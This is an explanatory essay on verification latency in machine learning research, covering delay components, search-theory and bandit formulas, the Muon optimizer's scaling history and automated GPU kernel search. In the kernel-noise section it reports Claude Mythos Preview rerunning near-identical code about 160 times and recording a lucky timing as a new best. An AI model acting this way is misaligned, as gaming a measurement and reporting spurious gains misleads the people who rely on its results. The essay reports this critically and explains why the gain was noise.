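# Verification latency across the steps of machine learning research

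## What is verification latency, and how do the steps of machine learning research rank by it?

Verification latency is the time between committing to a research decision and being able to see whether it worked. It varies widely in machine learning. An engineer who rewrites a small piece of code to make it faster can find out within minutes whether the rewrite worked. A company that changes how it trains its largest model may wait months, and a research group that commits to a new kind of model may wait years.

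The payoff of a decision is the result researchers hope to get from it, such as a faster training run or a more capable model. Because payoffs tend to come late, researchers rely on proxies, which are measurements that stand in for the payoff but come sooner or take fewer resources. For instance, a small model's score after a day of training can be a proxy for the score a large model will reach after two months.

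The term comes from the study of data streams, where a program makes a series of predictions and the correct answers arrive later. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes null latency, where the answer arrives immediately; intermediate latency, where it arrives after a finite wait; and extreme latency, where it never arrives. A bank that grants a loan faces intermediate latency because, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes, a default shows up months after the decision. In research, verification latency is the time between making a decision and learning whether it was correct.

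### The basic terms

Most current AI models are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the data. A language model learns to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training covers the shorter stages that follow, which turn this text predictor into something people can use. One of these stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The stages before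 post-training take most of the money. In *OLMo 2 32B*, its announcement of an open model, the non-profit institute Ai2 reports that they took over 90% of the training budget.

All this happens on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and a training run calls its kernels repeatedly. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. A hyperparameter sweep is a set of runs that differ only in these settings.

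An AI research agent is a program, built around a language model, that does parts of this work itself, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it, reading the result and choosing what to try next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, covers ten stages of research, from ideation to closed-loop iteration, and observes that agents can often produce a piece of research before the field has a reliable way to judge it.

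### Where the time goes

The delay has four parts: preparing the test, waiting for machines, running the test and reading the result. Any of the four can be the longest, though the running time is the easiest to notice because training software logs it automatically.

Preparation takes the longest in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a study of how to build safe behaviour into models at an earlier stage of training. One fine-tuning run on a 4-billion-parameter model takes about an hour and a half on the study's four GPUs. Generating the data takes three to five days per model size, roughly fifty to eighty times as long. Preparation can also take longer than training in a popular benchmark where a whole training run lasts three minutes. Compiling the code adds about five minutes to the first run, according to SourcePulse's *modded-nanogpt by KellerJordan*.

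Reading the result can also take as long as the run. For one small model in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), preparation took under ten minutes, the RL run between 20 hours and three days, and the evaluation up to another three days. A plan that counted only training time could have missed half of the wait or more. The evaluation is also only the part of reading that a machine does. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that an AI system may produce an analysis within moments, but establishing whether it is reliable may mean going back to the original sources, reproducing a result or consulting another expert. How long this takes depends on how novel the work is and how much is at stake, so faster chips do little to shorten it.

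Published accounts rarely mention the time researchers spend waiting for machines, but the few compute budgets that teams have released show why they wait. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of training the open language model SmolLM3, lists 276,480 GPU-hours for the main pretraining run and 161,280 for tests and debugging. When tests of that size share machines with the main run, some jobs have to wait.

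### Delay, cost, noise and automation

A test's delay and its cost are different quantities, although money can sometimes buy a shorter delay. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a search through 50 candidate scoring rules that took about 40 hours on a single consumer GPU. A standard test at Hugging Face, which trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, takes about a day and a half on eight data-centre GPUs. The second test takes nearly as long as the first but uses about seven times as many GPU-hours, on far more expensive chips. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying it. It treats feedback latency, which it describes as ranging from milliseconds to years, as one component of the cost of verification.

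Noise is variation in a result that the decision under test did not cause. *SignMuon* (2026) compares several optimizers, the rules that turn each measured error into a change in the parameters, in five-minute training runs. It repeats each run with three random seeds, which set the starting conditions. On a dataset of simple stories, the method under study reached a loss of 1.999, varying by about 0.004 across seeds, and a rival reached 2.132, varying by about 0.014. Three seeds are more than enough to detect a gap that large. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would require many more, which would use more compute but take no longer if enough machines were free to run them in parallel. Speed and reliability are therefore separate qualities, and Hugging Face asks for both in a test.

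Verification latency is separate from whether a machine can do the checking. A program can record the loss from a month-long pretraining run without human help. An experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that a proposed experiment answers the wrong question, but be unable to write down a rule that a program could apply.

The AI researcher Jason Wei has set these properties next to each other. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei proposes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task, and breaks this checkability into five conditions:

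1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The check tracks the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The check gives a graded score, so that one solution can rank above another.

Speed is only one of the five conditions. Timing a kernel meets all of them well, except that it takes minutes rather than "a few seconds". A large pretraining run has an agreed, graded and fairly steady measure in its loss, but it is slow, and it also fails the third condition if it fills the whole cluster. A research direction meets hardly any of the conditions, since researchers may disagree even about what would count as success. The slow steps of research therefore tend to be harder to verify in other ways too. If AI does better on the fast steps, speed could be the reason, but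 so could any of the other four conditions, or something else.

### The steps in order

The table ranks eight steps of machine learning research by how long each step's own test usually takes. The one exception is large RL runs, which are listed below pretraining even though they can be shorter, because they start from a pretrained model. All the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a different model size or a larger cluster can change any of them several-fold.

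| Step | Measurement | Time to a first proxy | Time to the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel timing | Correctness and running time of one operation | Minutes | Hours to weeks, in the next full training run that uses the kernel |
| Short training run | Loss after a fixed time, or time to reach a fixed loss | Minutes | Weeks to months, in a large model |
| Hyperparameter sweep | Loss or test score at each setting | Under an hour for one setting, a day or two for the sweep | Days to months, in the run that uses the winning setting |
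| Mid-scale comparison | Loss and test scores of models that differ in one choice | A day to several days | Weeks to months, in a large model |
| Pretraining run | Loss during the run, test scores afterwards | Minutes to hours, from the first part of the loss curve | One month to several |
| Large RL run | Average score of the model's answers, then results on new tasks | Minutes, after each training step | Days to weeks |
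| Deployment | User votes, usage, failures | Days | Months to years |
| Research direction | Whether successive results add up to a better method | Months | Years |

The ranges at the top and in the middle agree with those in *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), which puts the wait for feedback at 2 to 30 minutes for GPU kernels, 2 minutes to an hour for machine learning engineering, and under a day to several months for automated research on language models. These figures count only verification, so the full delay, including preparation and queueing, is longer.

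The search through scoring rules gives a fair idea of how long a sweep takes. Each candidate took 40 to 50 minutes, and the whole search took about 40 hours. The mid-scale row is based on the day-and-a-half test at Hugging Face, which ran more than 100 such experiments while developing SmolLM3. Some trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the 11 trillion used in the final run. That run took 24 days on 384 GPUs according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*. The later playbook gives a figure of 30 days, which includes downtime. SmolLM3 is a small model by current standards, so a month is nearer the bottom of the range for final runs than the top.

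RL runs vary more in length. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a study of how poorly scores before RL can predict results after it, each run took up to five days on eight GPUs. Ai2 extended the RL run of its Olmo 3 32B Think model by 21 days on 224 GPUs, which brought substantial gains in mathematics and other areas.

The last two rows of the table have the weakest evidence. A first proxy for success in deployment can arrive within days. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* (2025) dates the release of Kimi K2, a large Chinese open model, to 12 July 2025, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that by 17 July over 3,000 user votes had placed it fifth on a public leaderboard. These votes record which answers people like. It takes longer to learn whether the model is worth its cost or does harm that nobody noticed in testing, and the months in the table are an estimate by analogy with delayed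 outcomes such as loan defaults. For research directions, the best available evidence is a general statement by Hugging Face that good architectures and training setups take "years of iteration across many organizations".

In the top four rows of the table, the payoff column hardly changes because all four steps often serve the same distant goal, a better large model. These steps count as fast because a usable proxy arrives early. The delay therefore depends on the decision and its purpose, and the same experiment can have a short delay for one person and a long one for another. For example, the NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. A contestant who wants the record gets the payoff at the end of the run, which by early 2026 took about a minute and a half. A laboratory that tries the same change to improve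 its next large model has only a proxy at that point.

### Two delays within one step

Delays can differ widely even within a single step, as they do for kernels. A kernel typically runs in milliseconds or less, but checking a new one takes minutes, because it means compiling the kernel, running it, comparing its output with a trusted version and then timing it. Rozanov and colleagues use this sequence of checks. Kernels that don't compile fail early, so they take less time to check than good ones.

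A kernel is only one part of a training run, and the run may spend most of its time elsewhere. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI research agent that refined several kernels in the speedrun code and judged them by the time of the complete run, which was the measure that mattered in the contest. After eight iterations, the record fell from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. Finding out how much time the same kernels would save in a month-long run on hundreds of chips would require a run of that sort, because other operations and the traffic between chips also take time.

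The contrast is starker in RL, where checking an answer can take almost no time but checking the decision to train on such answers takes days. Checking whether a model has solved a mathematics problem can require only comparing two numbers. In the first RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to train reasoning models for Cantonese, all the scoring over 150 training steps took about eleven seconds (0.003 hours). The second stage took 76.4 hours for the larger of the project's two models, and most of that time was spent producing the answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) similarly measured that producing answers took 84% to 91% of RL time for a code model and a mathematics model. Statements that RL works on tasks with "instant" feedback refer to the time it takes to check an answer.

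### One optimizer, from seconds to months

Most rows of the table draw on the history of an optimizer called Muon. AdamW, for years the usual optimizer for language models, adjusts the step for each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters together. It takes a running average of recent gradients (which determine the direction in which the loss falls fastest) and evens out its strength across directions so that a few do not dominate the rest.

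Early tests of the Muon optimizer were about as short as training runs get. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimizer cut the record for training a small image classifier on one GPU from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reports that it lowered the NanoGPT speedrun record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a result the contest's log, *modded nanogpt*, dates to 4 October 2024. According to PyTorch, at 1.5 billion parameters Muon matched the performance of an older reference model about 25% sooner than AdamW did.

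None of this settled whether Muon would help a large model. Almost five months after the speedrun record, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) still wrote in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that its scalability "has not been proven". They found that larger runs needed weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too big, and a careful adjustment of the size of each update. With these changes, their experiments suggested that Muon needed about half the computation of AdamW for the same result. They then used Muon to train a model of 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. In May, the company Essential AI reported in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) that Muon keeps its efficiency better than AdamW when each training step processes a very large batch of data, as it does on big clusters.

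The next larger test revealed a new problem. *Kimi K2* trained a model of 53 billion parameters with Muon, and the model's attention logits, the raw scores that set how strongly each token draws on the others, soon passed 1,000. Logits that large usually lead to instability and occasionally wreck a run. The team added a rule that shrinks the relevant parameters whenever a score exceeds a limit. They then used Muon with this rule to train Kimi K2 itself, which has about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Even then, the scores sat at the limit of 100 early in training and settled into a stable range only after about 30% of the steps.

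Kimi K2 was released nine months after the speedrun record, a gap roughly ten million times as long as the 2.6-second run. A good part of that time went into preparation rather than running tests, because the Moonshot team behind both the 16-billion-parameter model and Kimi K2 had to work out each repair before the next scale was worth trying.

A finished trillion-parameter model does not by itself show how much Muon contributed, because measuring that would require training the same model with AdamW. Better evidence came later from other groups. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese-language project that compared the two optimizers on about 25 billion tokens, saw steadier training with Muon and adopted it for the full run. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared them on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, where Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW. The size of the gain is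 less certain. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* puts the speed-up for optimizers of this family at 30% to 40% over a well-tuned AdamW, well short of a factor of two. By June 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was using Muon for most parts of its own large model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In September, almost two years after the speedrun record, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a variant that treats each attention head separately does better than the original.

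## Why does a slow answer limit an automated search?

An automated search works in rounds. In each round, it proposes a change, tests it, and uses the result to choose the next change. A round takes at least as long as its test, so slower tests leave time for fewer rounds. How much this limits the search depends on how many tests can run at once, how often a proposed change succeeds, and whether each step has to wait for the previous result.

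### How many tests fit into a week

Rozanov and colleagues put the first part of this argument into two formulas. A search with a time budget B, which can run k tests in parallel and waits a time τ for each result, gets

M = kB/τ

tests. If every candidate has the same probability p of being good enough, independently of the others, the search finds at least one good candidate with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M.

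Suppose that one candidate in a hundred works and that a search runs for a week on one machine. If each test takes five minutes, the machine can run 2,016 tests, and the chance that all of them fail is about two in a billion. If each test takes five hours, it can run only 33, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 28%. If each test takes five days, it can finish only one, with a 1% chance of success.

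| Delay | Tests in a week, one machine | Chance of success | Tests in a week, 100 machines | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,016 | Almost 100% | 201,600 | Almost 100% |
| 5 hours | 33 | 28% | 3,300 | Almost 100% |
| 5 days | 1 | 1% | 100 | 63% |

The independence assumption is strong. A language model asked for a hundred ideas may return the same few in different words, in which case a hundred tests amount to far fewer independent ones. But a search that learns from its failures raises p as it goes, which the second formula leaves out.

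### Do long delays defeat data-driven methods?

Rozanov and colleagues go much further, hypothesizing that longer delays in verification "pose a fundamental limit to purely data-driven methods". Their argument starts from the "bitter lesson", the thesis that general methods which scale with data and computation eventually outperform methods with built-in human knowledge. They observe that nearly all the successes behind this thesis involved problems whose answers came back in under a second. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from about 4.9 million games, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned from about 5 million problems with checkable answers. A million checks would take 114 years at an hour each, and more than 19,000 years at a week each.

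A million checks would take 114 years if they ran one after another (k = 1 in the paper's formula). A thousand machines would finish them in 42 days.

A method that starts from an already capable model may also need fewer than a million checks. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train a language model to write GPU kernels. Each of the 40 training steps covered 8 tasks, with 16 parallel attempts at each task and 4 turns per attempt, for a total of 20,480 kernels. If each check took an hour, one machine would need more than two years to check them all. But only 160 rounds (40 steps of 4 turns) had to run in sequence, so 128 machines could do all the checking in a week.

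The hypothesis is more convincing when each test needs a lot of hardware. Even on a thousand machines, a million week-long checks would take 19 years, and a slow test in machine learning usually occupies many machines. Running a thousand tests the size of SmolLM3's final run at once would need 384,000 GPUs. Long delays therefore make brute-force search very expensive, but this limit depends on budget and loosens as chips get cheaper.

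### What width cannot buy

Serial depth also limits a search, whatever the budget. It is the number of rounds that must run one after another because each depends on the result of the last. Parallel width is the number of tests that can run at the same time. Fifty improvements that each build on the one before have a serial depth of at least fifty, so the search must wait for at least fifty test results in turn. That takes about four hours if each test takes five minutes, ten days if each takes five hours, and 250 days if each takes five days.

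Running more tests in parallel still helps a search approach this minimum. Suppose a test takes a day and one candidate in a hundred yields the next improvement. One machine needs about 5,000 days on average to find all fifty. With a hundred machines, each daily round of tests has a 63% chance of finding the next improvement, so the whole series takes about 79 days on average. A thousand machines take just over 50 days, and a million would still take 50. The minimum is lower if some improvements are independent, because the search can then find several in one round and combine them.

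On one machine the tests run in sequence anyway, so learning from each result adds no waiting. With many machines, a search can either run all its tests at once or spread them over several rounds to learn from earlier results. Baronio and colleagues compared these options using 128 kernels per task. When their trained model made 128 separate attempts, its best kernels averaged 0.65 times the speed of the standard PyTorch version (a task with no correct kernel counted as zero). With 32 chains of four turns, in which the model saw how its previous kernels had done, the average rose to 1.02, and with 16 chains of eight turns it reached 1.10. The model without the extra training showed the same pattern at lower speeds, rising from 0.42 to 0.53. Eight turns require eight waits instead of one, which adds perhaps half an hour for kernels but would add seven months for a test that takes a month.

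Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, found a similar advantage with slower tests, each of which trained a small language model for 25 minutes. When GPT-5 proposed 240 ideas in three rounds of 80, with later rounds drawing on earlier results, it did significantly better than when it proposed 240 ideas without feedback. Over ten rounds, though, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, so more rounds help only if the model can learn from the results.

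In an extreme case from mathematics, taking more measurements at once barely speeds up a search. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, studied the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function that may have sharp creases. In each round, an algorithm may measure the function at many points, up to any fixed power of the number of dimensions n. They proved that for the hardest such functions, the error shrinks no faster than 1/√r as long as the number of rounds r stays below roughly n^(1/3). An ordinary algorithm reaches the same rate with one measurement per round. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds, even with many machines measuring in parallel. The proof builds functions out of blocks, so that the values measured in one round give no information about the later blocks.

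This is a worst case. Balkanski and Singer point to a family of selection problems with diminishing returns, where parallel measurements cut the number of rounds from the order of n to the order of log n. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, contain steps that cannot efficiently run in parallel. Machine learning research probably has both kinds of problem. Researchers can try twenty learning rates in parallel, but the repairs to the Muon optimizer came in sequence because each problem showed up only in a larger run.

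### An experiment with only one delay

Rozanov and colleagues tested their hypothesis on the 100 simplest problems in KernelBench, a benchmark in which a model must replace PyTorch code with a faster GPU kernel. The baseline, which they call data-driven, was iterative refinement, in which the model writes a kernel, sees the result and tries again. Their own method adds human knowledge about the order in which programmers solve such problems. It follows the usual sequence of checks, from compiling to timing, and after each failure gives the model a prompt written for the stage at which the kernel failed.

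The prompts helped all six models in the main comparison write working code. The share of kernels that compiled rose from 38% to 69% for Mistral's Devstral 2. The share of correct kernels rose from 21% to 33% for gpt-oss-120b, from 9% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 4% to 11% for Qwen3-14B. Gains in speed were much smaller. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the original stayed at 5% for Devstral 2, and only one model showed a statistically significant improvement on the speed measures. The paper notes that the significance test is less reliable for that model because its repeated runs did not vary.

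The experiment did not vary the delay. Every run used the same kind of task, with checks that take minutes, so the results cannot show that human knowledge becomes more valuable as answers get slower. A direct test would compare the two methods under several delays, or at least under several limits on the number of checks.

The experiment did vary how much code the models had seen in training, and the advantage nearly disappeared for the coder models. With the extra prompts, correct kernels rose from 22% to 23% for Qwen3-Coder and from 18% to 20% for DeepSeek-Coder. Among the smaller models in the appendix, Qwen3-4B fell from 5% to 2%. Rozanov and colleagues take the coder results as support, because human knowledge mattered more where data was scarce. But the results also suggest a way around slow feedback. A model trained on code that people have already written can start the search with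 much of the knowledge it needs, without running any tests to get it.

Evidence from the same benchmark also counts against the idea that a delay of minutes makes data-driven methods fail. *CUDA Agent* (2026), published four months before the hypothesis, reports that a model trained with large-scale RL wrote correct kernels for 98.8% of tasks and beat PyTorch's automatic compiler on 96.8%. It is still unknown whether RL could do the same with delays of days.

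### What theory says about late feedback

Mathematicians have studied delay with a model called the multi-armed bandit. A learner has K options with unknown rewards and chooses one in each of n rounds. Its regret is the total reward it would have earned by always choosing the best single option, minus the total it earned. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than n, so its average regret per round falls towards zero.

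Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that the price of delay depends on how the rewards arise. In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution. Delay then adds a term to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much option i falls short of the best one per round, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of its results outstanding at any one time. If no result takes longer than τ rounds, the extra term is at most proportional to τ and does not grow with n. The learner loses some reward on the choices it makes while it waits, but this loss becomes negligible over a long enough period.

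In an adversarial problem, the rewards may change in any way from round to round. When each answer arrives τ rounds late, the paper's method runs τ + 1 copies of an ordinary learner in rotation, so that each copy gets the answer to its last choice before its next turn. If one copy has regret of at most f(n) over n rounds without delay, the total regret with delay is at most (τ + 1) · f(n/(τ + 1)). Usually f grows like √n, in which case a delay of 99 rounds multiplies the bound by ten.

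Joulani and colleagues said they had no proof that this multiplication was unavoidable for bandits, and later work improved on it. According to *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020), an early bound for K options, n rounds and a fixed delay d was of the order √(dKn log K), in which the delay multiplies the number of options. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, reached the order of √(Kn) + √(D log K), where D is the sum of all the delays. This matches the best possible result up to a constant. For ten options, 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100 rounds, the old bound is about 4,800 and the new one about 1,800, ignoring constants.

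All these results measure delay by the number of decisions rather than by hours. A website has to keep choosing advertisements while it waits to see who clicks, so it makes thousands of decisions. A laboratory whose only cluster is busy with a five-day test makes one decision that week, so a guarantee about long-run averages is of little use to it.

Batched bandits are closer to how researchers work. The learner chooses a batch of trials, sees all the results together and then plans the next batch, as in a clinical trial. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, analysed the case of two options, and Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number. With K options and n trials in b batches, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is of the order √K · n^(1/(2 − 2^(1−b))), up to logarithmic factors.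 The table shows how quickly this approaches the value for a learner that sees each result immediately, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor √K.

| Batches | Regret grows like | With a million trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | n^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | n^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| As many as trials | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |

These figures come from a method in which the learner tries all the remaining options equally often in each batch before the last, and drops those that are clearly worse when the batch ends. It spends the last batch on the best remaining option. With three batches and a million trials, the first batch ends after about 2,700 trials and the second after about 139,000.

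Gao and colleagues proved that on the order of log log n batches are necessary and sufficient to match the worst-case regret of a fully adaptive learner, up to logarithmic factors. Problem-dependent regret is a stricter standard that accounts for how far apart the options are. Under this standard, on the order of log n batches are sufficient, and at least on the order of log n / log log n are necessary. Choosing batch sizes in response to earlier results brings essentially no further gain.

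A handful of rounds can therefore replace a million. This doesn't contradict the minimum of fifty delays for fifty improvements, because a bandit's options are all fixed at the start and testing only ranks them. The theory suits a comparison of known settings, such as a hyperparameter sweep, much better than a series of inventions in which each result helps determine what to try next.

Infrequent sharing of results can also slow a search. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies k machines that look for a good option together, each seeing its own results immediately. If the machines share results only once, at the end, they find a good option about √k times as fast as one machine, and no method can do better in general. For a hundred machines, the speed-up is tenfold. With about log(1/ε) rounds of sharing, where ε is the acceptable shortfall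 from the best option, the speed-up reaches the full factor of k. A hundred research agents that work separately and pool their findings only at the end could waste much of their hardware for the same reason.

### Three ways out

A search limited by slow answers can improve its chance of success by running more tests at once, shortening the delay, or testing better candidates. When p is small, the success formula is close to 1 − e^(−pkB/τ), so doubling the number of simultaneous tests, halving the delay, or doubling the share of candidates that work has about the same effect. In the one-week example with a five-hour delay, the chance of success rises from 28% to about 97% with ten machines, a half-hour test, or candidates that work one time in ten. When improvements must build on one another, however, running more tests at once stops helping once nearly every round succeeds, and only a shorter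 delay reduces the minimum time.

Getting an answer sooner usually means using a proxy for the full result. Researchers stop weak runs early or test a change on a small model first. *MLE-World* (2026) takes a newer approach and trains a model to predict the output of machine learning programs without running them. At each step, an agent compares the predicted results of several candidates and runs only the one it selects. Another version also uses the predictor's confidence to decide when a real run is necessary, which saved running time while broadly maintaining performance.

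Better candidates can come from expert knowledge, as with the prompts for GPU programming, or from a filter that rejects poor ideas before they are run. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that judges which solutions look better, then runs its choice to verify it. The agent converged six times as fast as agents that run everything and got 6% better results.

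Rozanov and colleagues object that a learned predictor only moves the delay to collecting its training data, because it has to learn from real results, which arrive as slowly as before. This objection is weak for experiments that take minutes, since a team can collect thousands of results. It is much stronger for pretraining, where a laboratory that completes a few month-long runs a year has very little data to train a predictor on.

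## What has automation achieved where a check takes seconds or minutes?

Automated search gets its fastest feedback in machine learning research from testing kernels, which usually takes a few minutes per test. In early 2025, the best models rarely wrote kernels that ran as fast as ordinary code. By late 2026, models were replacing the algorithms behind some operations, and an AI system held first place on public leaderboards. Some of the most spectacular results turned out to be false because the quick checks had missed errors.

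### One round, step by step

The search starts from a slow but working version of an operation, usually written in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. Each round then has six steps:

1. A language model writes a new kernel. This takes seconds to minutes, depending on how long the model reasons first.
2. A compiler turns the code into instructions for the chip. This takes at least a minute per kernel, according to Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*.
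3. A test program runs the new kernel and the original on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. Chips round numbers, so the program accepts small differences up to a set tolerance. This takes about a second.
4. The chip runs the kernel a few times untimed to warm up, because the first runs include one-off costs such as loading the code. This takes less than a second.
5. The test program times repeated runs and averages them, which takes up to half a minute.
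6. The search keeps the kernel if it is correct and fast, or discards it, and picks a starting point for the next round. This takes almost no time.

The settings differ between projects. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes an AI agent for problems of this kind, raised warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and timed runs from 10 to 128, and cut the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. The company Sakana AI averaged over 2,000 runs, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). If one run takes 1 to 15 milliseconds, the 160 runs in *The FM Agent* take at most 2.4 seconds and Sakana AI's 2,000 runs at most 30 seconds. Most of the round is therefore spent writing and compiling the code.

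*KernelShift* (2026) lists every step of one search, in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had to speed up a matrix multiplication on an Apple M4 chip. The starting code ran at 0.4% of the speed of the version in Arm's KleidiAI library. The agent's first attempt to use the chip's matrix unit didn't compile. The next two ran but gave wrong answers, because the agent had misread how one instruction selects its data. The first correct kernel for the matrix unit reached 37% of the library's speed, and using the whole unit brought this to 80%. The agent then found that most of the remaining delay came from rearranging the data before the multiplication, and by call 29 its code had reached 94%.

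Other systems develop several kernels at once. In each round, Lange and colleagues used a group of language models to write eight kernels. Other language models predicted which ones were likely to fail, and only the best four ran on a GPU. For the forward pass, in which a network computes its output, this filter raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. A whole search took less than two hours on four GPUs and cost about $5 in model fees per kernel.

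### Where noise enters

Timing noise matters most for very short kernels, because starting a kernel takes a small, fixed amount of time regardless of how well it is written. If starting takes 10 microseconds and the work takes 3, doing the work twice as fast lowers the total by only about 12%, which random variation can easily hide.

This was a problem in KernelBench, the best-known benchmark for AI-written kernels. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, reports that dozens of the original problems ran in microseconds. The lab enlarged them until each took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One simple operation's running time rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

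Noise is a bigger problem in an automated search because the search keeps the fastest result, which is often a lucky one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model finished an optimization task, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a better measurement. The code's stable median was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best.

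Anthropic describes that run as about two standard deviations from the median. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single run has about a 2% chance of being that fast, but 160 runs have about a 97% chance of including at least one that fast. The 1.4% improvement was therefore no evidence of a better kernel. A simple remedy is to time the winner again and count only the new measurements.

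*CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes a system that ran more than a thousand agents at once and found that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited progress. One fix to how the system restarted its processes raised the evaluation rate 3.6-fold. In the same time, the system beat a search with a fixed bandit-style rule on 35 of 38 problems, because it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. Two kernels that share a GPU can slow each other down, so a reliable timing usually needs a GPU to itself. How much of a kernel search can run in parallel therefore depends more on free GPUs than on the number of agents writing code.

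### From KernelBench to the records of 2026

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks, ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. It reports fast_p, the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch original. The best models at the time matched PyTorch in under 20% of cases.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) showed that much of this weakness came from how researchers had used the models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. In the original set-up, the best kernels from any model averaged a speedup of 1.05x. METR then built an agent that made eight attempts in parallel and based each new attempt on an earlier one, favouring fast ones. With this agent, the same three models together reached 1.81x, and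 adding the newer o3-mini raised the figure to 2.01x. Where no kernel beat the original, METR counted the speedup as 1.

Most models had 300 attempts per task, and their results were still improving at the end. Run eight at a time, 300 attempts take about 38 rounds, or about two hours of waiting at three minutes per round. The search cost up to $35 per task, compared with less than $1 in the original study. METR estimated that optimizing a task with o3-mini pays for itself once the code has run for 27 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

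Quick attempts also helped agents in an earlier comparison with people. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave AI agents and human experts the same research engineering tasks. On the kernel task, two models each found a solution that beat those of all nine human experts. Most of the agents' solutions across the benchmark brought no improvement, but the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the humans did. This approach is practical only when a failed attempt takes little time.

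Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company has repeated with every model it releases, which lets readers follow progress over time. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks.

| Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x |
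| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52x |

A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x, but we can't infer from this how long a human would need to reach 52x, or whether a human could. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a speedup of real-world training. The rise from 3x to 52x is more informative, because the test stayed the same.

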